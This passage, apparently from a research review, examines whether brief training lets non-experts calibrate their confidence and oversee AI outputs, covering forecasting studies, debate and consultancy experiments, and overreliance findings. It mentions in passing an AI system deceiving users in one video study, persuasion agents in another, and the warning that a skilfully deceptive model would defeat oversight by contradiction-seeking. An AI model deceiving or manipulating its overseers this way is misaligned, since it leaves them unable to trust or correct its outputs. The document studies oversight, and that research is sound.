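| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

(A negative figure for overconfidence means underconfidence.)

The trained group still had the lowest calibration error, so the effect of a few sessions can last for months. The eight people who knew the research were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they all ended up underconfident. A briefing that only warns people about overconfidence could also make them underconfident.

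The last row shows sensitivity to difficulty, which is the change in people's confidence between easy and hard questions as a share of the change in their accuracy. An ideal judge would score 1. Training had not made people any more sensitive. Suppose a trained caseworker is right about 80% of an AI system's outputs and is 80% confident on average. The agency then replaces the system with one whose errors are harder to spot, and her accuracy falls to 60%. With a sensitivity of 0.30, her confidence falls by six points, to 74%, and she is overconfident by 14 points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group may have done well partly because the new test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

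### Lessons about the subject, or about oneself

Most briefings teach the subject and give people no record of their own judgements. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared teaching the subject with giving people such a record, in a single two-hour session with 84 students who knew little about art. Everyone first heard a short explanation of calibration. Each student then saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods.

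Researchers then randomly assigned the students to three groups. Each student in the first group saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it for two to five minutes with a researcher, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The second group heard a 30-minute art history lecture, received a handout on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

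| Training and slides | Right answers | Overconfidence, in points | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56% → 58% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73% → 75% | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture, hard | 57% → 71% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Art lecture, easy | 74% → 81% | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither, hard | 58% → 60% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
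| Neither, easy | 75% → 79% | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Feedback made students less overconfident but no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture made them better at telling the periods apart, most clearly on the hard slides, but it did not reduce their overconfidence and significantly increased it on the easy slides.

Adding overconfidence to accuracy gives a rough figure for average confidence. By this estimate, confidence rose by about 15 points on both kinds of slide after the lecture, to around 90%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but by only seven on the easy ones. The students seem to have become surer of everything by the same amount, regardless of how much the lecture had helped.

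On the hard slides, the lecture improved the Brier score from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback improved it from 0.293 to 0.259. An agency that looked only at these scores would think the lecture was the better course and miss that its graduates were about 90% confident and 71% right.

Stone and Opel think the lecture gave students too much faith in its rules, because it presented the features of each period as fairly absolute. They add that the students' reaction was reasonable, since the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people studied samples of European and American handwriting and had to work out the differences for themselves. They became more accurate and less overconfident.

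A trainer might get some of the benefit of feedback with very little effort. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers were, if anything, slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. A briefing on an AI system could open with five outputs that look fine but contain serious errors. It would also need some sound outputs later, or trainees might learn to reject everything.

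Stone and Opel recommend combining subject lessons with calibration feedback, which seems sensible, but none of their students got both. They also tested everyone immediately after the training and let students keep their graphs and notes during the test.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, tried teaching people a method for estimating probabilities. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results, extending Barbara Mellers and colleagues' analysis of the first two. Each year the forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to training or no training.

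The training took less than an hour. It explained calibration and resolution, warned about common biases, and taught people to average independent estimates and to start from a comparison class by checking how often similar events have happened before. A director could use a comparison class for AI by asking how many earlier systems that passed the same audit later had to be withdrawn.

Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the second year, the trained group scored 0.34 and the untrained group 0.39. The tournament scored forecasts from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions these equal 0.17 and 0.195 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. The gain is modest but remarkable for an hour of training, and the trained group was still ahead at the end of each nine-month season. According to Chang and colleagues, training improved both calibration and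 resolution.

These forecasters were unlike most lay overseers. In the last two years, about two thirds reported graduate education, and the analysis covered only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. They could also see their scores and ranking, so the hour of training came with months of practice and feedback. Untrained forecasters also had that practice and feedback, so practice alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, the same hour of training might do less for a caseworker who never finds out whether she was right.

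It is also unclear which lesson helped. In the first year, some forecasters learned probability and others learned to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions. The two groups improved about equally. Forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were especially accurate, but those questions may have been easier.

### Intelligence analysts who became less sure of everything

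Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback. In one exercise, trainees choose between two imaginary bets: winning $1,000 if their answer is right, or spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower her stated confidence. Another exercise tells trainees to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

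Analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations before and after the course. They gave their confidence on 20 true-or-false statements and, for each of 20 cities, a range they were 90% sure contained the population. They started out underconfident about the statements and very overconfident about the ranges.

Average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to one, but the final figure is close to zero because two opposite errors offset each other. Analysts became much better calibrated on the ranges, though they were still overconfident, and became even more underconfident about the statements. People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course shifted everyone towards less confidence without teaching them to monitor their own judgement better.

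The study had no comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days. Still, it is hard to see why confidence would fall on both tasks without training. The course seems to push trainees toward lower confidence. Its tables describe two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and trainees hear that they will probably be overconfident.

An agency sometimes needs its staff to be more confident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes had earlier analysed more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. A caseworker who doubts too many of her correct verdicts will send too many files to a second reader, who then has less time for the files she got wrong. An agency should find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a course.

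### Picking up confidence from a machine

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged blood cells. They received brief instruction in probability but no personal calibration training. The novices were in three groups, all of which practised with predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were far too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, more than 80% of which were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the model's verdicts.

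Only the overcautious display improved novices' calibration, probably because they had been giving extreme answers too often and the corrected display showed them no uncertainty to copy. A well-calibrated display can therefore be a poor way to teach calibration to someone much less accurate than the machine.

The researchers also checked whether these novices had learned which cells deserved more doubt. They adjusted everyone's answers for their general level of confidence and measured how much information remained. That amount had risen only slightly, and no more than it had among people who saw only verdicts. The novices had picked up general caution from the machine, much as the analysts had from their course.

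This could cause trouble after a briefing. The paper cites a 2025 study in which people's confidence moved towards that of the AI they worked with. Most had been overconfident at the start, and their calibration got worse. A caseworker could leave a course well calibrated and then spend months using a system that displays 99% confidence on almost every file. Deliberately understating the system's confidence to prevent this would be risky, because she needs the true figure to decide when to rely on it. The researchers say any such teaching display should be open about what it is. They tested everyone within one session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted or would have carried over to another task.

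### Good forecasters and the future of AI

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, offer a harder test of whether calibration carries over to questions about AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

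Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, by the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people had changed their minds, even among the most active.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to reconcile with participants carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where no result would soon show they were wrong. The format may also have contributed. Participants commenting on the announcement recalled hastily written notes, mostly anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. A live debate might work better, but an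 organiser who gives rival experts one afternoon before a citizens' panel should not expect their views to converge.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
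| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because faster progress in general would make all four results more likely. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one underlying trend drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a poor forecast.

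The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general rule such as "expect faster progress" would have improved their AI forecasts and made these worse. Kelly and Mandel's analysts had the same difficulty, since a correction learned on one kind of question can be in the wrong direction for another.

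Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. So forecasting skill carried over to some extent, although individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming current trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. An agency could do the same by having several overseers judge a case separately before they discuss it.

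People who did well on these short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-range risks than everyone else. Scores on the short-range questions therefore do little to help an approver decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Forecasting AI progress is also a different task from checking an AI system's outputs, and a reviewer can at least practise on those outputs. Stone and Opel's students judged 100 slides in 20 minutes, but a recruiter who needs two minutes per file would take more than three hours to judge 100. Somebody would first have to work out the right answers. The recruiter would also need new files and a new graph whenever the system changed enough to make its errors easier or harder to spot.

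## How well do non-experts judge the output of AI systems?

Stone and Opel's students judged pictures, but an overseer often has to judge written answers with supporting reasons, which may persuade her even when the answer is wrong. Researchers in scalable oversight study this by giving non-experts hard questions that specialists have already settled, along with help from an AI model that is better at the subject than they are but makes mistakes. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021 and called them "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the specialists'.

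People often do better with the model than without it, but that may only be because the model is more accurate than they are. A harder test is whether they beat the deferral baseline, the score they would get by accepting all of the model's answers.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test, and were about stories too long to finish in the five minutes allowed. On both tests, people using the model did better than either unaided people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

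Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which they assign a single AI system an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 by three teams, led by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In Michael's experiments, human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan's team found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were less accurate.

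The debaters in the more successful experiments could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton's team, using AI models as judges, found that debate without this advantage did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Consultancy is also a weak baseline. A judge who always believes a consultant that is wrong half the time scores 50%, but an agency is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong so often. If its system is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90%, and a method that beats consultancy could still score well below that.

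### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people against a more realistic baseline. In Study 1, 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers asked the model, GPT-3.5, the questions directly, it answered exactly 75% of them correctly. Each participant got three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had not.

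Participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial. They learned that the assistant was right most of the time but sometimes made things up, and they practised stating probabilities with an example about drawing balls from a bag. They also learned tactics from Bowman's experiment, such as asking for specific facts, or resetting the conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted its earlier answer. Then they questioned the assistant for about seven minutes per question.

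Alone, participants got 55% of the answers right, little better than guessing. With the model they got 71% right, which is a large improvement but still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring. The published figures allow a rough account of where the four points went:

| Model's original answer | Participant right | Participant not right |
|---|---|---|
| Right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |
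| Wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

Participants avoided 72 of the model's mistakes but failed to accept about 103 of its right answers. On two-choice questions, an overseer beats the deferral baseline only if

$$c(1-a) > ra$$

where $a$ is the share of the system's answers that are right, $c$ is the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and $r$ is the share of its right answers that she rejects. In Study 1 the left side was about 0.094 and the right side about 0.134.

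This condition gets harder to meet as AI systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer who rejects only 2% of its right answers must correct 38% of its wrong ones just to match the system's own accuracy. The participants in Study 1 corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers but rejected 18% of the right ones.

Even the 72 successes overstate what questioning achieved. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 the model had supported the right answer throughout, despite getting the question wrong earlier, so the participant only had to agree. In 12 others, the participant had apparently entered the wrong answer by mistake, asked an outside source, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told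 them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

### Hearing both sides

Half of the participants in Study 1 also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they began questioning it. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants, but this overall difference was not significant. They did do better on the questions that the model had originally got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

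The Brier scores went the other way, with people who had read the arguments scoring worse (0.376) than those who had not (0.329). These are almost certainly two-sided scores, which add the squared gaps for both answers and so are twice as large as scores on the usual 0-to-1 scale. On the usual scale, a group that was right 73% of the time would score only 0.27 even if everyone in it was 100% sure of every answer, and could reach 0.376 only by being far surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If the scores are two-sided, halving them puts both groups ahead of always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 on the usual scale.

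Halving the scores gives 0.188 with the arguments and about 0.165 without them. Someone who accepted every answer from the model and always gave it a 75% chance of being right would score

$$0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2 = 0.1875$$

or 0.375 in the two-sided form. So the people who read both arguments did no better than this simple rule, while those who did not read them did slightly better, even though fewer of their final answers were right than the model's. Their probabilities must have carried some information about which answers deserved doubt. They also had a handicap, because the tutorial told them only that the assistant was right most of the time and never gave the figure of 75%.

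Reading both sides seems to have made people doubt the model more in general. This helped when the model was wrong, but it lowered their scores on the three out of four questions where they should have been confident. An agency that mainly wants to catch serious faults might accept this trade-off.

### Why people did so well in 2022

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's experiment to find out why those participants had beaten the model. If cross-examining the model was the reason, longer conversations might be expected to end in better answers. On the MMLU questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, people did best when they sent no messages.

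Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose a person thinks she knows the answer to 40% of the questions and is right about 95% of those. On the rest she can only guess among four options, so she gets about 53% right alone. The model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If she answers the 40% herself and accepts the model's answer to the rest, she gets

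$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 80\%$$

She scores ten points higher than the model without evaluating any of its output. If a better model gets 98% right, the same strategy gets 96.8%, so she would do better to always defer to the model.

The length of the conversations doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Cross-examination could still have helped with some of those questions. The strategy also can't explain the gains on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the whole story and conversation length made no significant difference. But the reanalysis weakens the case that ordinary people can learn to check a more knowledgeable model by questioning it.

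### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4, and stated a new probability. They then did about 20 minutes of online research, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that the answers were right most of the time.

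Half of the participants also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The lists did not help, as participants who had them got 73% right and the others got 74%. In the first wave of the study, participants with the lists did slightly worse than those without, but this difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Specialists reviewed the lists for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

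Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But a caseworker who looks into a doubtful output and becomes more confident in it might reasonably think she has checked it, even though her confidence could have risen if the output were wrong.

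*Confirmation Bias*, the shorter version published the following year (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes participants who had grown surer of a wrong answer. Several had looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and found nothing. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed one anyway. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 15% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right should be

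$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.85} \approx 77\%$$

The participant should therefore be only two points more confident than before. Checking some of the claims in an answer has the same weakness, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. In one of the Lojban questions, GPT-4 correctly translated most of a sentence before reaching the one word on which the two options differed. Someone who checked only the opening words would have learned nothing about which option was right.

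Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI answer, and they also got 73% right on average. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the lists. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so the narrow spread among people who saw them suggests that most stayed close to them. That may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

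Both models are now very old, and current models would make fewer mistakes on such questions. People would therefore be right more often if they always accepted the model's answer, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

### Debates about Covid, climate and unfamiliar science

More recent experiments with human judges have found better results for debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate improved both accuracy and calibration, and outperformed consultancy by between 4% and 10%. On Covid-19 claims, people with mainstream views improved by up to 15.2%, while sceptics improved by 4.7%. People who begin with a mistaken view may therefore gain less from debate than those who are already mostly right.

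The AI judges in the same work did about as well as the people or better. Human judges got 70.1% right after a debate, and an ordinary AI judge got 69.8%. AI judges that the researchers had given human-like backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single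 consultant instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate clearly helped these people, but they still did only slightly better than chance. The comparison with consultancy is less certain than it appears from the two results, because the groups were nine points apart after reading, and with roughly 100 people in each, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points.

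A judge could have done much better by asking a model directly. Without any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time. Debate is meant to help people when they have reason to think a model might mislead them, but an overseer with no such reason would be less accurate judging a debate herself than asking a model.

Judges who were more confident were right more often. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiments, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of the judgements made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so 85 may not have meant an 85% chance of being right. If it did, the most confident judges were overconfident by at least ten points. An agency could accept these high-confidence judgements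 and send the rest to a second reader, but a quarter of those it accepted would be wrong.

Accuracy also improved when Carro and colleagues combined several people's separate judgements in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones. These groups were right 65.3% of the time after reading the debates. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it made little difference to their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Agencies that want several opinions on an AI output could save time by combining separate judgements instead of holding a meeting.

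When Recchia and colleagues published in 2026, they knew of no method that had been shown to beat "open consultancy" with human judges and a leading AI model. This comparison matters for oversight because in open consultancy the model argues for its own answer, as a deployed system normally would. Carro and colleagues made their consultant argue for each side in turn, so their experiment doesn't provide the comparison.

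### Too much trust and too little

When people see an AI system's suggestion on a hard question, they may follow it too often. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI model was unsure, the kind an agency would most want a person to check. The model was right on 46 of them. People took its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Noticing a mistake is not enough to correct it when there are more than two possible answers, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 29% of the questions right.

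People can also follow an AI system too rarely. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% right alone and 50% right after seeing the AI system's answers. They had learned that the system had been right about 76% of the time, so most would have gained a lot by deferring more. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI system's answer when it differed. Explanations then made participants more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

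*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar findings from other teams. In a study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence relied too little on AI advice. In experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A briefing that tells everyone to trust AI less would have helped some of these people and harmed others.

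People's confidence was often a poor guide to whether the AI system was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. Explaining the system's verdict or its uncertainty did not change their confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, sometimes with an AI system that deceived them. They typically accepted its answers, so their accuracy fell considerably, but they were about equally confident with or without AI help.

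### Do lessons about AI help?

In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin used short lessons on machine learning to study how well lay people judge AI output. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that such tutorials can reduce overreliance on AI advice, but that the effect varies with the task and the person.

Several studies from 2026 tried newer kinds of lesson. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated model answers, and chose which of two responses would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Afterwards, the 274 participants rated their own AI literacy on ten questions. The role-play group scored 55.2 out of 70 and the video group 51.4.

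That is a self-rating, so it can't show that the role-play group knew more. But Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour. Each participant talked to an AI agent that tried to get a charity donation, get money for no stated reason, or steer them towards a particular hotel. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower in the role-play group. The agent succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the lesson may have made people harder to persuade in general. An overseer has to resist bad advice and accept good advice, and this experiment did not test whether people could tell the two apart.

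Zhou and colleagues showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of using AI for health questions, while others saw only the usual short disclaimer. The cards reduced trust in AI, especially when they dealt specifically with health, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models least reported the most trust in them and the most confidence in deciding when to rely on them. Apart from two factual questions about AI, all the measures were self-reports, so the study does not show whether the people who trusted AI less after the cards would have made better decisions.

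### Practice with and without answers

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) told some lay people that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result of an AI model that looks for skin cancer. The 418 participants then rated how far they trusted each of 15 predictions by the model and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's real performance.

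Only one part of the introduction, learning about this weakness, reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the model's performance. The set of 15 cases a person happened to see affected this match much more than what she had learned beforehand. People also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate. Their ratings did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

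Participants in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) learned fast from feedback. On each of 50 rounds, they saw a brief animation of coloured dots and an AI system's verdict on which colour had more, with a confidence figure. They judged whether the AI system was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI system was right half the time, so the deferral baseline was 50%. The median participant finished in nine minutes.

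| What the AI's confidence was like | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical around 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe how a person reads the display with the formula

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the confidence the AI system displays and $v$ is the chance that the person thinks it is right. General trust is $b$, and $w$ is how much attention she pays to differences in displayed confidence. After each round, she adjusts both according to how surprising the result was. At the start, the typical participant thought that an AI system reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. Someone who learns only to distrust the machine lowers $b$, but to tell its good answers from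 its bad ones she needs the right $w$.

With the reversed display, $w$ has to become negative, and 44% of people failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds. Their average $w$ ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the display but not to read it backwards. In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

Accuracy here measures skill, and the gains were large for nine minutes. But the task was much easier to learn than most oversight would be, because people had only the confidence figures to consider, and these were informative enough for an ideal judge to get 97% right. A recruiter might learn just as quickly what her system's 80% means if somebody told her which rankings were wrong. She would still need other skills to find errors that the system makes with high confidence.

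### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues studied how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admissions test and let them use ChatGPT. With its help, participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four. People with higher self-rated AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

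The researchers did not try to raise anyone's AI literacy, so this doesn't show that lessons about AI make people overconfident. People who think highly of themselves may report both high AI literacy and high scores. The result is still a reason not to choose overseers by self-rated literacy. A firm that had its most confident AI users check outputs might get people who are worse than average at noticing their own mistakes.

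The studies measured quite different things:

| Study | Instruction or practice | Outcome | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Tutorial with a median of 18 minutes | Right answers and stated probabilities | Skill |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play as a language model | AI literacy, and giving in to persuasion | Self-report and behaviour |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cards about risks | Trust, and confidence about when to rely on AI | Self-report |
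| Ventura and colleagues | Introduction to a model's limits | Ratings of trust and accuracy | Self-report, compared with the model's real performance |
| Li and Steyvers | 50 rounds with answers | Telling right AI verdicts from wrong ones | Skill |
| Fernandes and colleagues | None | Test scores and people's estimates of them | Skill, with literacy by self-report |

### Nobody has tried days of training

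None of these studies gave people days of training. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 took the same 18-minute tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Li and Steyvers showed that practice with answers works on a very simple task, but they did not test people again later or on a different AI system.

Study 2 came closest in length to a multi-day briefing. Its participants spent about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, for a total of about 16 hours of research, as much as a two-day course. But the procedure included no feedback on whether their answers were right, so someone misled by GPT-4 on the fifth question could make the same mistake on the fortieth.

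It remains unknown whether several days of practice with answers would help non-experts beat the deferral baseline on hard questions, or mainly make them more confident. Nor is it known whether the practice would still help after a new model replaced the one they had practised on. Researchers could begin by repeating Study 2 and showing half the participants, after each question, the right answer and a specialist's account of where the AI system went wrong. All participants would then judge answers to new questions without that help, including some answers from a different model.

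## Which oversight tasks could a briefed lay person do?

An institution might give a lay overseer jobs other than checking an AI system's answers, and a short briefing may prepare people better for some of them. The jobs differ in how much technical knowledge they require and how much of it lay people already have.

| Task | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risk | A citizens' panel decides whether a machine may refuse someone a benefit | Knowing what the consequences are and who bears them |
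| Question experts | A director asks who paid for a supplier's test | Knowing what to ask and noticing an evasive answer |
| Check that people followed a procedure | A board member checks that a promised test took place before launch | Access to records, and a procedure clear enough to check |
| Spot faults in single outputs | A recruiter finds an applicant whom the system ranked too low | Knowledge of the job and of how the system fails |
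| Judge a safety case | An approver decides whether a developer has shown that a new model is safe enough | Finding the weak points in a technical argument |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

A briefed lay person could decide whether a machine should be allowed to refuse benefits. This doesn't require understanding neural networks, and a day or two is probably enough to explain what happens to the people it refuses. Lay people could also use records to check whether procedures were followed, but such a check can pass even when the procedure itself doesn't catch any problems.

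The school lessons in Uganda and Kenya suggest that people can quickly learn to ask experts "compared with what?", but a director also has to recognise a bad answer, which is harder.

Faults are easier to spot for an overseer who already knows the subject. A cardiologist who reviews an AI system's diagnoses mainly has to learn how the system fails. A caseworker who checks an AI system's legal arguments also has to learn some law. That can go very badly, as it did for the freelancers who researched GPT-4's legal answers.

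### What the employer has to supply

Even an overseer who spots a fault may be unable to do anything about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
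- **epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- **self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out;
- **fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Knowledge alone achieves little when an overseer can't act on much of what she notices. Suppose a recruiter notices 40% of an AI system's serious errors but has the time and authority to correct only half of those, so she corrects 20% of the total. If a course helped her notice 60%, she would correct 30%. If her manager instead let her correct every error she notices, she would correct 40% without taking the course.

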